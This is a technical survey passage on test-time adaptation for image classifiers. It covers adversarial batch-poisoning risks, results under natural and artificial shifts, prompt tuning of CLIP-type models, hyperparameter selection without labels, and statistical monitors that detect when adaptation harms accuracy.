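An ordinary classifier predicts each image's class independently, but with test-time adaptation the prediction also depends on other people's images. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker adds a few images to a batch to change the predictions for other people's images, without altering those images. The attacker may want to have one particular image assigned to a chosen wrong class, to do this without disturbing the other predictions, or to raise the error on the whole batch.

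Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's current parameters and can see the other images in the batch but not change them. The attacker has no access to the training data and, in most of the experiments, doesn't know which adaptation method is in use. An attacker who controlled 5% of the batch could get a chosen ImageNet-C image misclassified as intended in more than 92% of attempts. The attack worked against six adaptation methods and remained effective when the malicious images had to look inconspicuous.

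That success rate is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday risk. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with the necessary access. An outsider who couldn't see the other images in the batch would have to prepare images that work against many possible batches, which should be harder. An outsider could more plausibly get the parameters if the network is a public download, but would then have to keep track of how adaptation changes them over time.

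Malicious images can act through the batch statistics or through the parameter updates. Wu and colleagues attacked BN networks with strong results while largely ignoring the updates, so test-time normalisation is vulnerable even without entropy minimisation. In Tent's online version, an update can affect only later batches. GroupNorm and layer normalisation block only the first route, while MEMO blocks both because it resets after every image. NOTE predicts images one at a time but keeps its updates for later images, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to test data exposes a network to attack.

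Wu and colleagues' defences mainly make the normalisation statistics more robust. One gives some weight to the stored source statistics, which the attacker can't alter. Another limits changes in later BN layers, where the attack has the most effect. They also report that combining more robust statistics with networks trained to resist adversarial examples is effective. Because these defences rely partly on source statistics, they also weaken the correction for a real shift.

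Medians are another possible defence, since extreme values affect them much less than means. If 5% of a channel's activations lie 20 standard deviations above the average of the rest, the mean moves by one standard deviation, while the median moves by less than 0.07 if the rest are normally distributed. But activations are often skewed, so their median can differ from their mean even without an attack, and the later layers were trained on activations centred on the mean. The network might therefore need retraining before it could use medians safely.

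Resisting Wu and colleagues' attack is a separate problem from correcting adversarial examples as another kind of shift. An attacker alters an adversarial example to change the prediction for that same image, while Wu and colleagues' attack targets images that the attacker never touched, so a method could resist only one of them. For normalisation alone, the evidence on adversarial examples is also discouraging, since Benz and colleagues found that replacing the stored statistics made networks less robust to them.

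## Results on natural shifts, medical images and large pretrained models

Most of the results so far come from classifiers trained on ImageNet or CIFAR and tested on photographs corrupted by software. A new hospital or camera can change the images, the mix of classes and even the labelling practices at once. Many newer systems also use transformers pretrained on far larger datasets. When a gain disappears in such a setting, either the shift or the model could be the cause, so studies that change only one of them are the easiest to interpret.

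### Three methods on 75 corruptions

In their August 2026 study of CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha changed only the corruption. They used one WideResNet-28-10 and compared test-time normalisation, Tent and their own implementation of EATA with the unadapted network. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the five severities, in percentage points:

| Corruption group | Test-time normalisation | EATA | Tent |
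|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.9 | 26.1 | 28.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Digital | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Weather | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Adaptation helped least with weather, the usual example in arguments for adapting a car's camera, because the unadapted network was already fairly accurate in those conditions. The hardest condition was the heaviest impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with normalisation and to 67.0% with Tent. Adaptation reduced accuracy slightly on a few mild corruptions. On the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 1.14 points with Tent and 0.79 with normalisation alone.

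EATA's results differed from those of normalisation alone by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to EATA's filter for unreliable images, but its filter for repetitive images is a more likely cause. They set that filter's similarity threshold to 0.05, the ImageNet value. This is too strict for ten classes and should reject nearly every image after the first batch, so the result is weak evidence of how EATA performs with a suitable threshold.

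Each method also ran on a stream of 256 batches without a reset. The stream cycled through six corruptions at severity 5, with 32 batches of each, so the first two were repeated at the end. No method collapsed. Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second on Gaussian noise, and from 86.5% to 86.7% on motion blur. Normalisation alone had the same accuracy both times, but it could not have deteriorated because it carries nothing over from earlier batches.

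This is a mild test of stability. RDumb, which resets the model on a fixed schedule, first resets after 1,000 updates, about four times the length of this stream. Collapse is also unusually unlikely on CIFAR-10. In Press and colleagues' much longer runs, Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 but collapsed on ImageNet streams. The pattern of large gains on heavy noise and small losses where the network was already accurate agrees with earlier work and probably holds more widely, but the exact figures are for one network, ten balanced classes and artificial corruptions.

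### Hospitals, faces and cameras

The largest recent comparison on natural shifts, *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 adaptation methods and the unadapted model on tissue images in 2,958 runs. One task was to find tumours in lymph-node images from the five hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset, and the other was to sort images of colorectal tissue from a new group of patients into nine types. The models were two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3) and three transformers, one pretrained on pathology images.

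They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. With two classes, this is the probability that the model gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows average changes from the unadapted model, with lower ECE meaning better calibration:

| Method | Change in AUC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 |
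| SAR | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| EATA | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| Test-time normalisation | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| ROID | −0.039 | +0.020 |
| T3A | −0.134 | +0.199 |

Bahumanya and colleagues found that no method raised the average AUC by more than 0.001. They report only changes in AUC, so the lack of improvement could mean either that adaptation failed or that the models had little room to improve. T3A, which did worst, replaces the classifier's weights for each class with an average of the features of test images that the model classifies confidently.

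The average also understates the harm from test-time normalisation because it includes the three transformers, which have no BN layers for the method to change. If all runs count equally, the method's average loss on the two convolutional networks is about 0.033, roughly twice the figure in the table. Tent avoided this loss, which is odd because the original Tent uses the same batch statistics. The entropy updates may have offset the loss, or the implementation may have handled the statistics differently.

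Tent's stable average contrasts with the hospital pairs where Nielen and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to chance. AUC alone might not show such a failure, since a model can classify every image as normal and still rank the tumours highest. Calibration should show it, but Tent's calibration didn't change either. The two studies used different networks, and Bahumanya and colleagues adapted only the transformers' last normalisation blocks and final classifier.

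Bahumanya and colleagues also compared maps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction, which a pathologist might inspect. On their index, where 1 means an unchanged map, test-time normalisation scored 0.63 on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on EfficientNet-B3. LAME scored 1 because it does not change the network. Yet in 31 of its 174 runs, ECE rose by more than 0.05 while AUC barely changed, so an unchanged map does not show that the predicted probabilities are still reliable.

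Results on faces are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) moved classifiers between datasets that differed in how the pictures were collected, who was in them and how annotators labelled them. The largest gain was 11.34%. Tent and SAR did best on clean target data, SHOT on data noisier than the source, and T3A where the two datasets differed most. T3A was the worst method on tissue, so a ranking from one natural shift may not hold for another. A method given only unlabelled faces can't learn the new annotators' rules, which limits what adaptation can recover.

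The WILDS benchmark is a collection of datasets with real shifts, including changes of camera and region. One dataset, iWildCam, has 323,847 pictures of 182 animal species. Its cameras differ in angle, lighting, background and vegetation, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025). Another, FMoW, has satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, and the images vary by region and date. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that WILDS data are heavily unbalanced between domains and between classes.

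Test-time normalisation assumes that each batch contains a representative mix of classes. Wildlife camera images can break this assumption, as class-ordered benchmarks do, because a camera at a waterhole may photograph little but zebras for hours. A good score on balanced corruptions is therefore weak evidence that the method would help on iWildCam, a dataset of such images. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP* does report gains on iWildCam of 2.1 and 5.1 points in macro-F1, a score that gives every species equal weight. But those gains are over another adaptation method, so they don't show how much adaptation improves an unadapted model.

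### Transformers have nothing to replace

Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which normalises each input by its own mean and variance and stores no training statistics. Of the two original remedies, only updates to parameters therefore remain, usually to the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each feature. (Methods that alter activations or correct the final predictions are still available.)

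Layer normalisation removes some shifts by itself. For example, it normalises an image's features of 1, 2 and 3 to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A corruption that doubles all three features, or adds 5 to each, leaves the normalised values unchanged. A corruption that adds 5 only to the first gives 6, 2 and 3, which normalise to 1.37, −0.98 and −0.39. BN with batch statistics would cancel this change if it affected every image equally, because BN normalises each channel separately. Layer normalisation spreads the change to the other features, so later layers receive a different pattern.

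Parameter updates can still improve accuracy a lot under artificial corruption. In Niu and colleagues' tests, SAR nearly doubled a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C, even though the model had no stored normalisation statistics. The lack of stored statistics alone therefore can't explain the near-zero gains on tissue images.

### Tuning the prompt of a vision-language model

CLIP can classify images without training on the classes in question. Its text encoder turns a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" into a feature vector $t_c$ for each class, and its image encoder turns the picture into a vector $f$. The probability of class $c$ is

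$$p_c=\frac{\exp(\cos(f,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(f,t_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ is a small fixed number. With $\tau=0.01$ and two classes, similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 give probabilities of 95% and 5%, so a slight movement of the text vectors can change the predicted class.

Shu and colleagues used this in 2022 for test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which leaves both encoders unchanged and adjusts the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. For each test image, it proceeds as follows:

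1. It makes a batch of altered copies of the image (64 versions in the comparison below) and predicts the class of each.
2. It keeps the predictions with the lowest entropy and averages them.
3. It takes a gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of this average.
4. It classifies the image with the new prompt, then restores the old one.

This is close to MEMO, but it changes far fewer parameters and discards the uncertain copies. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, compared TPT with later methods under identical conditions. They used CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. One group of tests contained ten specialised datasets, such as aircraft, flowers and textures. The other contained ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). These are the average accuracies:

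| Model and test data | Unadapted | TPT | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, specialised datasets | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet variants | 40.7% | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| SigLIP, specialised datasets | 73.9% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| SigLIP, ImageNet variants | 67.3% | 68.2% | 72.4% |

The results in the last column are optimistic because the best method was chosen after seeing the labels. On the specialised datasets, six of the seven methods tested on SigLIP did worse than no adaptation, and one lost five points.

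ZERO raised SigLIP's average accuracy on the ImageNet variants by five points. Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%, while the other three sets gained 1.2 points on average. ZERO doesn't update any parameters. It chooses the class by a vote among the model's most confident predictions on different versions of the image, so the benefit here comes from using several versions rather than from minimising entropy.

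Huang and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion when they varied the strength of the updates on CLIP. Increasing the number of steps per sample from 1 to up to 20 gave limited, diminishing gains, and the amount and quality of the test-time evidence mattered more. Sheng and colleagues found that higher accuracy often came with worse results on their other measures, which included calibration and resistance to adversarial examples.

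### Small objects and large backgrounds

Prompt tuning can fail badly when the model has to label every pixel. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (September 2026) used a version of CLIP that separates a named object from its background. Each method adapted the model to one image at a time and then reset it.

The score is the Dice coefficient. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to the object and $B$ the set that truly belongs to it,

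$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

If a lesion covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 800, 600 of them correctly, Dice is $1{,}200/1{,}800=0.67$. A model that labels the whole image as background scores 0, even if the lesion covers only 5% of the image and 95% of the pixels are therefore labelled correctly.

The test data were skin lesions, everyday objects (VOC), objects that stand out in a scene (DUTS) and pets:

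| Method | Skin lesions | VOC | DUTS | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.486 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.610 |
| Tent on layer normalisation | 0.427 | 0.542 | 0.184 | 0.627 |
| EATA | 0.466 | 0.536 | 0.194 | 0.614 |
| SAR | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.200 | 0.610 |
| TPT | 0.006 | 0.253 | 0.087 | 0.700 |
| Class-balanced prompt adaptation | 0.587 | 0.578 | 0.296 | 0.783 |

TPT removed almost all of the skin lesions from the model's predictions. It also halved the score on VOC, where updating layer normalisation helped slightly. But it raised the score on pets, which fill much more of the picture.

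The loss averages over all pixels, so the larger region has more influence on the update. Let $z$ be a pixel's score for object minus background, and suppose 90 pixels have $z=-0.5$ (background) and 10 have $z=0.5$ (object). If the update can only add the same number to every score, each background pixel contributes −0.118 to that number and each object pixel contributes +0.118. The average is −0.094, whereas it would be zero with equal numbers of both. As the scores fall, the background pixels' contributions grow and the object pixels' contributions shrink. After five steps of size 1, the object pixels' scores have fallen to −0.17, so every pixel is labelled background.

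Measurements on the real model support this account. The background's total gradient was typically 17 times as large as the object's on skin lesions, compared with 3.7 times on VOC and 1.4 times on pets. After one entropy step on the text vectors, a uniform shift across the image accounted for between 89% and 99% of the squared change in pixel scores. All pixels share the same two text vectors, which is probably why prompt tuning fails more severely than updating layer normalisation.

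Imbalance doesn't fully explain these results, because updating layer normalisation lowered the score on DUTS even though the ratio there was 2.7, lower than on VOC. The unadapted model was already poor on DUTS, so many of the predictions the update reinforced were wrong.

The successful method in the last row trains on the model's most confident pixels and gives object and background half the weight each. Without this balancing, its score on skin lesions fell from 0.587 to 0.003. The unbalanced version used pseudo-labels instead of entropy, so unequal pixel counts can make either kind of loss fail. All the results come from one family of models, and the researchers had to rewrite several competing methods to work on pixels.

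### CAMA and the remaining benefit

Kang and Guo designed CAMA to prevent the collapse of CLIP-type models on corrupted images. It updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in both encoders and minimises

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction in a batch of $B$ images and $\pi$ is a reference distribution over the classes. The first term is Tent's loss, and the second keeps the average prediction close to the reference.

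CAMA estimates $\pi$ from the first few batches, before any update. It uses only the model's ranking of the classes for each image, because corruption can inflate a probability far more than a rank. The top class gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. CAMA scales these weights to add up to 1, averages them over the images, adds 0.05, raises the results to the power 0.1 and rescales them again.

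The last steps make the reference nearly uniform. If three classes were ranked in the same order for every image, the average weights would be 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, but $\pi$ would be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. CAMA therefore comes close to assuming that all classes are equally common. Kang and Guo report that the reference works as well as the true class distribution, but the benchmarks they used for this comparison are balanced, so a nearly uniform reference would do well regardless. They acknowledge that CAMA needs a memory of earlier images when the classes in a stream are strongly correlated over time.

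CAMA sets $\lambda$ by comparing the gradients of the two terms, then multiplies its excess over 1 by $B/(B+C-1)$, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the number of classes, because a small batch carries little information about many classes. For ImageNet-C, with batches of 64, this factor is 0.06, and the resulting $\lambda$ is between 1.00 and 1.15. At $\lambda=1$ with a uniform reference, the second term is $\log C-H(\bar p)$, and CAMA's loss equals SHOT's information maximisation loss plus a constant. With 1,000 classes, CAMA therefore minimises nearly the same loss as SHOT did in 2020, but online and over a small set of parameters.

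Kang and Guo tested seven models at severity 5, resetting at each new corruption. These are the accuracies:

| Model | CIFAR-10-C: unadapted | Tent | CAMA | ImageNet-C: unadapted | Tent | CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.2% | 62.0% | 79.5% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 34.9% |
| SigLIP | 59.0% | 59.9% | 78.4% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 37.2% |
| MetaCLIP | 75.9% | 84.5% | 87.3% | 31.5% | 33.0% | 39.9% |
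| EVA-CLIP | 81.1% | 81.7% | 90.7% | 37.0% | 38.3% | 50.4% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 64.2% | 41.5% | 78.6% | 27.2% | 12.3% | 38.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.1% | 12.1% | 58.3% | 11.2% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 42.5% | 13.0% | 64.0% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 24.7% |

CAMA improved every model, by 10 to 23 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 8 to 13 on ImageNet-C, and took about 1.2 times as long to run as Tent. Tent did worse than no adaptation on the last three models. The comparison may understate Tent's performance on the two ResNets, since Kang and Guo kept the models' stored BN statistics, and Wang and colleagues had found that Tent does worse that way. But Tent also failed on a transformer under moderate corruption, falling below the unadapted CLIP ViT-B/16 from severity 2 onwards with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C.

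A model that starts out more accurate can also gain more from adaptation. EVA-CLIP had the highest unadapted accuracy on ImageNet-C and the largest improvement, 13.4 points. In 2020, by contrast, pretraining on billions of images removed nearly all the benefit of replacing BN statistics. Evidently, updating parameters can still help broadly pretrained models on heavy artificial corruption.

Adaptation helps much less under natural shifts than under corruption. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, BATCLIP gained more than five points on corrupted images but 0.3 on natural ones. TPT gained 0.9 points for SigLIP on the ImageNet variants and 0.2 on the specialised datasets, and the best average gain on tissue was 0.001 in AUC. Users of a strong model who expect a new hospital or camera, rather than heavy noise, can expect a gain of about a point or less, with a real chance of a loss. This estimate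 comes from fairly small image encoders, most of them several years old, and may not apply to the much larger multimodal models of 2026.

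## Choosing settings and detecting harm without labels

All the methods above require the user to choose settings such as the learning rate, the number of gradient steps and which parameters to update. Developers normally choose these by comparing accuracy on labelled validation images, but a deployed model has no labelled images from the target distribution.

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) present TTAB, a benchmark covering ten adaptation methods. When they varied the learning rate and the number of steps, a poor combination lowered Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2 points and SHOT's by up to 64.4.

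Even test labels don't fully solve the problem of choosing settings when a network adapts online. TTAB selects settings with an *oracle*, a rule that uses the true labels to find the most accurate version of the network. But each batch starts from the parameters left by the previous one, and the best parameters for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next. TTAB's episodic protocol avoids this dependence between batches. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* also reports that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the network, and that no method handled every common kind of shift, even with the best settings.

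### Tuning on other corruptions

Anyone with labelled photographs can corrupt them with software and tune settings on the corrupted copies. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tuned on the four extra corruptions of ImageNet-C, then kept the same settings for the 15 test corruptions and for their other large datasets.

They tuned entropy minimisation and a method called robust pseudo-labelling, which trains the network towards its own predicted class with the loss

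$$\ell=\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the current probability of that class and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the cross-entropy $-\log p$. A larger $q$ reduces the influence of doubtful labels. If $p=0.1$, the push on the class's score is 0.90 with cross-entropy and 0.28 with $q=0.5$.

These are the mCE values for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Method | mCE |
|---|---|
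| Unadapted | 76.7 |
| Test-time normalisation | 62.2 |
| Tent | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimisation, tuned | 51.6 |
| EATA | 51.2 |
| Robust pseudo-labelling, tuned | 50.5 |

Tuning alone improved entropy minimisation by about two points and almost closed the gap to EATA. (The paper reports that both tuned methods beat EATA, but in its results only robust pseudo-labelling does.) Untuned baselines can therefore make a new method look better than it is. Rusak and colleagues give the example of AdaContrast, which beat Tent on new datasets when Tent used its default settings.

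Tuned self-training also helped the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, which new normalisation statistics had not improved. Robust pseudo-labelling lowered its mCE from 51.7 to 40.9.

The best parameters to update seem to depend on the architecture. In convolutional networks, updating only the affine parameters worked better than updating all the weights. In a small vision transformer, affine updates lowered the mCE from 62.3 to 51.8, but updating all the weights lowered it to 43.5. Rusak and colleagues adapted the transformer with DINO, the self-supervised loss used to pretrain it, rather than entropy minimisation or robust pseudo-labelling, so the difference may come from the loss as much as from the architecture.

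Tuning on held-out corruptions works best when they resemble the shift in deployment. Two of the four, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble corruptions in the test set. A hospital that doesn't know how its next scanner will differ can't choose corruptions to match.

### Selection rules without test labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared rules that a user could apply in practice. They ran adaptation methods on five datasets in batches of ten, with eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, and tried eight further configurations for EATA and SAR. Each of these rules then picked one configuration without using test labels:

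- source accuracy: the highest accuracy on labelled source images after adaptation
- transfer: the configuration that did best on another labelled benchmark
- entropy: the lowest prediction entropy on the test images
- consistency: the most similar predictions for altered copies of the same image
- neighbourhood density: the tightest groups of features with similar predictions

For comparison, they also chose settings using 100 randomly chosen test labels and using all the test labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted network scored 18.0%. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with a loss that makes the features of altered copies of the same image similar.

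| Selection rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Transfer | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 33.3% | 22.6% |
| Consistency | 29.8% | 23.4% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Neighbourhood density | 28.0% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| 100 test labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
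| All test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

Choosing settings by entropy gave very poor results for all three methods that minimise entropy, because a collapsed network has the lowest entropy. Consistency and density have the same flaw, since a network that always predicts one class is perfectly consistent, and a single tight cluster can score well on density. Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend choosing by a measure that the method does not optimise, such as consistency for Tent. The resulting accuracy was usually within a few points of that achieved by choosing with all the labels, though EATA still lost 12.6 points on ImageNet-C.

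The choice of rule also changes how the methods rank. Averaged over the datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth when settings were chosen using all the test labels, but Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five label-free rules. EATA has more settings, which makes it easier to find a good configuration with labels but also easier to pick a bad one without them.

MEMO was the only method for which every rule worked reasonably well. On ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C, the worst configuration chosen without labels was within 2.5 points of its best. MEMO resets after each image, so the effects of a bad learning rate can't build up. But its best accuracy on ImageNet-C is lower than that of the other methods in the table.

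The rules that worked consistently all used some labelled data, from either the source or the target. Source accuracy clearly separated collapsed networks from working ones, because a network that assigns everything to one class also fails on source images. But selecting by source accuracy often missed the best configuration, since the best network for noisy photographs may not be the best for clean ones. With 100 test labels, the selected configuration was usually within one percentage point of the best. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of 4.6 points, but choosing between configurations is easier than this suggests because they are all tested on the same images and the worst ones are much less accurate.

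A rule for choosing settings can work well on a short stream but fail on a longer one. On the original CIFAR-100-C test stream, the transfer rule brought Tent within one percentage point of the best configuration's accuracy. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the test images ten times, the same rule gave Tent 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best configuration.

Rusak and colleagues described self-training as robust to the choice of settings. They mostly adapted to one fixed shift, whereas Cygert and colleagues used small batches and let updates accumulate over a sequence of corruptions. Both findings may therefore hold under the conditions each group tested.

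Even choosing the best settings doesn't guarantee a gain either. On DomainNet-126, which contains images of objects in four visual styles, the best configurations of Tent, SAR and EATA reached 52.2%, 52.8% and 54.4%, while the unadapted network scored 54.7%.

### Estimating accuracy from changed predictions

If practitioners can't reliably choose good settings, detecting failure becomes more important. Press and colleagues estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation. Entropy minimisation works at first by tightening clusters, so it should change few predictions when the embeddings are already well clustered, and good clustering usually goes with high accuracy.

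Their method, *weighted flips*, records the network's predictions for 1,000 images, adapts with RDumb for 1,000 steps (just before its scheduled reset) and checks which predicted classes have changed. It then adds up the initial confidence percentiles of those images:

$$\mathrm{WF}=\sum_{i\ \text{changed}}c_i.$$

An image with a higher initial confidence than 90% of the others has $c_i=0.9$, so a change in a confident prediction counts for more. A curve fitted to labelled data converts the sum to an accuracy in per cent:

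$$f(\mathrm{WF})=0.00036\,\mathrm{WF}^2-0.32\,\mathrm{WF}+75.66.$$

If 100 predictions change and their average percentile is 0.5, the sum is 50 and the estimated accuracy is $0.9-16+75.66=60.6\%$. If the 100 changed predictions are more confident, with an average percentile of 0.9, the sum is 90 and the estimate falls to 49.8%.

On 23 datasets, the estimates for a ResNet-50 were off by 5.75 points on average. The next best method, COT, measures how far the network's outputs have moved from those on source data, and it was off by 8.17 points. Estimates that used the average confidence were off by 26.02 points. Schneider and colleagues' estimates from the Wasserstein distance had errors of a similar size or larger.

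However, COT did better than weighted flips on all four collections of corrupted images, with an average error of 2.2 points on ImageNet-C against 4.8. Weighted flips' lead came from other shifts, and its worst error was 21.6 points, on ImageNet-A. The curve also has a minimum of 4.6%, so its estimate can't be accurate when a model fails completely.

Fitting the curve requires labelled images, here the ImageNet validation set and the four extra corruptions. Press and colleagues reused the curve for seven other networks, and five had smaller errors than the ResNet-50. This may not hold for a new kind of shift.

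Weighted flips has a more basic limitation as a detector of harm, because the argument behind it concerns the accuracy of the *original* network. When no predictions change, the curve returns 75.7%, close to ResNet-50's accuracy on clean photographs. A low estimate therefore means that the data are difficult, but doesn't show whether adaptation is making the predictions better or worse.

### Disagreement under dropout

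*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the adapted network's accuracy on each batch. It runs the batch through the network ten more times with random units switched off (dropout), and measures how often the resulting predictions differ from the full network's.

The disagreement rate equals the expected error if the dropout copies behave like networks from independent training runs and the predictions of such networks are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that of the images that 70% of the networks assign to a class, 70% belong to it. Collapse violates calibration because the copies then agree on the same wrong class.

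AETTA therefore increases the estimate when predictions concentrate on a few classes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{error}}=\left(\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log C}\right)^{-3}\times\text{disagreement}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch and the dropout copies. If the disagreement is 2% and the entropy of $\bar p$ has fallen to 30% of its maximum, the factor is 37 and the estimated error is 74%. The correction fails if the copies agree on every image, because the estimated error is then zero whatever the factor.

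The correction can also inflate the error estimate when the stream is unbalanced but the network has not collapsed. Suppose there are two classes, one of them makes up 90% of a batch, and the network predicts these proportions correctly. The entropy ratio is 0.47, so a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error of 48%.

The benchmarks have balanced classes, so they don't test this case. The table shows the average error of three estimators, in percentage points, while six adaptation methods processed a sequence of 15 corruptions:

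| Estimator | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

The results for source accuracy agree with Cygert and colleagues' findings. On CIFAR-100-C, source accuracy was off by only 1.7 points for EATA, which had collapsed, but by 38.2 points for SAR, which was still working.

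Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to restore the original network. Their rule resets it when the five latest estimates are lower than the five before them, or when an estimate falls below a threshold such as 20%. The rule raised accuracy by 36.8 points for Tent and 48.6 for EATA, but lowered it by 5 to 6 points for SAR and two other methods that had not failed. A change to a harder corruption also lowers the estimates, so the rule probably discarded useful adaptation. The average gain over six methods was 11.7 points. Resetting whenever the corruption changed gained 8.7 points, and it requires knowing when the change happens.

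### Alarms with a limited false-alarm rate

An operator needs a rule as well as an estimate to decide when to take a model offline. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) provides an alarm meant to go off when the adapting network's average error since deployment exceeds the original network's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. The method limits the probability that the alarm ever goes off by mistake.

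Without test labels, the monitor has to infer errors from uncertainty. It flags an image if one minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. For any set of images,

$$\text{error}=P(\text{flagged})-P(\text{flagged, correct})+P(\text{unflagged, wrong}).$$

Only the first term on the right is observable. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the stream, the share of flagged but correct predictions is no larger than the same share on source data plus the share of unflagged mistakes. It follows that

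$$\text{error}\ \ge\ P(\text{flagged})-P_s(\text{flagged, correct}),$$

where $P_s$ refers to the source. (Their general version also covers other losses.) If 40% of the test images are flagged, and 4% of source images are flagged but correct, the error is at least 36%. With a source error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, this is well above the limit of 15%.

Both sides of the comparison need a margin for sampling error. An operator who checked an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every batch would eventually get a false alarm by chance. The monitor instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the sum of the error rates chosen for the source and test bounds.

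This guarantee requires independent test data and the assumption about flagged images. Consecutive video frames are not independent. A shift that made many correct predictions uncertain could break the assumption and cause a false alarm, and checking the assumption would require test labels.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A collapsed network makes confident predictions, so with a fixed threshold the monitor would flag almost no images and raise no alarm. Schirmer and colleagues reduce this risk by running the adapted network on labelled source images and resetting the threshold to the value that best separates correct predictions from mistakes. If the network has collapsed, nearly all its predictions on those images are wrong, so the new threshold should flag almost everything.

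Even a perfect monitor of this kind would react slowly to a late failure, because it averages over the whole stream. If the error is 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 90%, the average takes another 67 batches to pass 15%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, base their alarm on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the risk is above the permitted level, at odds that give no expected profit if it isn't. If the risk stays within the permitted level, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching that amount is a reason to raise the alarm. When the risk is classification error, settling each bet requires the true label, so the method suits systems that receive labels later.

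Some monitors test whether new data could have come from the same distribution as old data. They can raise an alarm for a harmless change, and earlier versions don't allow for adaptation to the shift. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that weights the data so that the monitor can adapt online.

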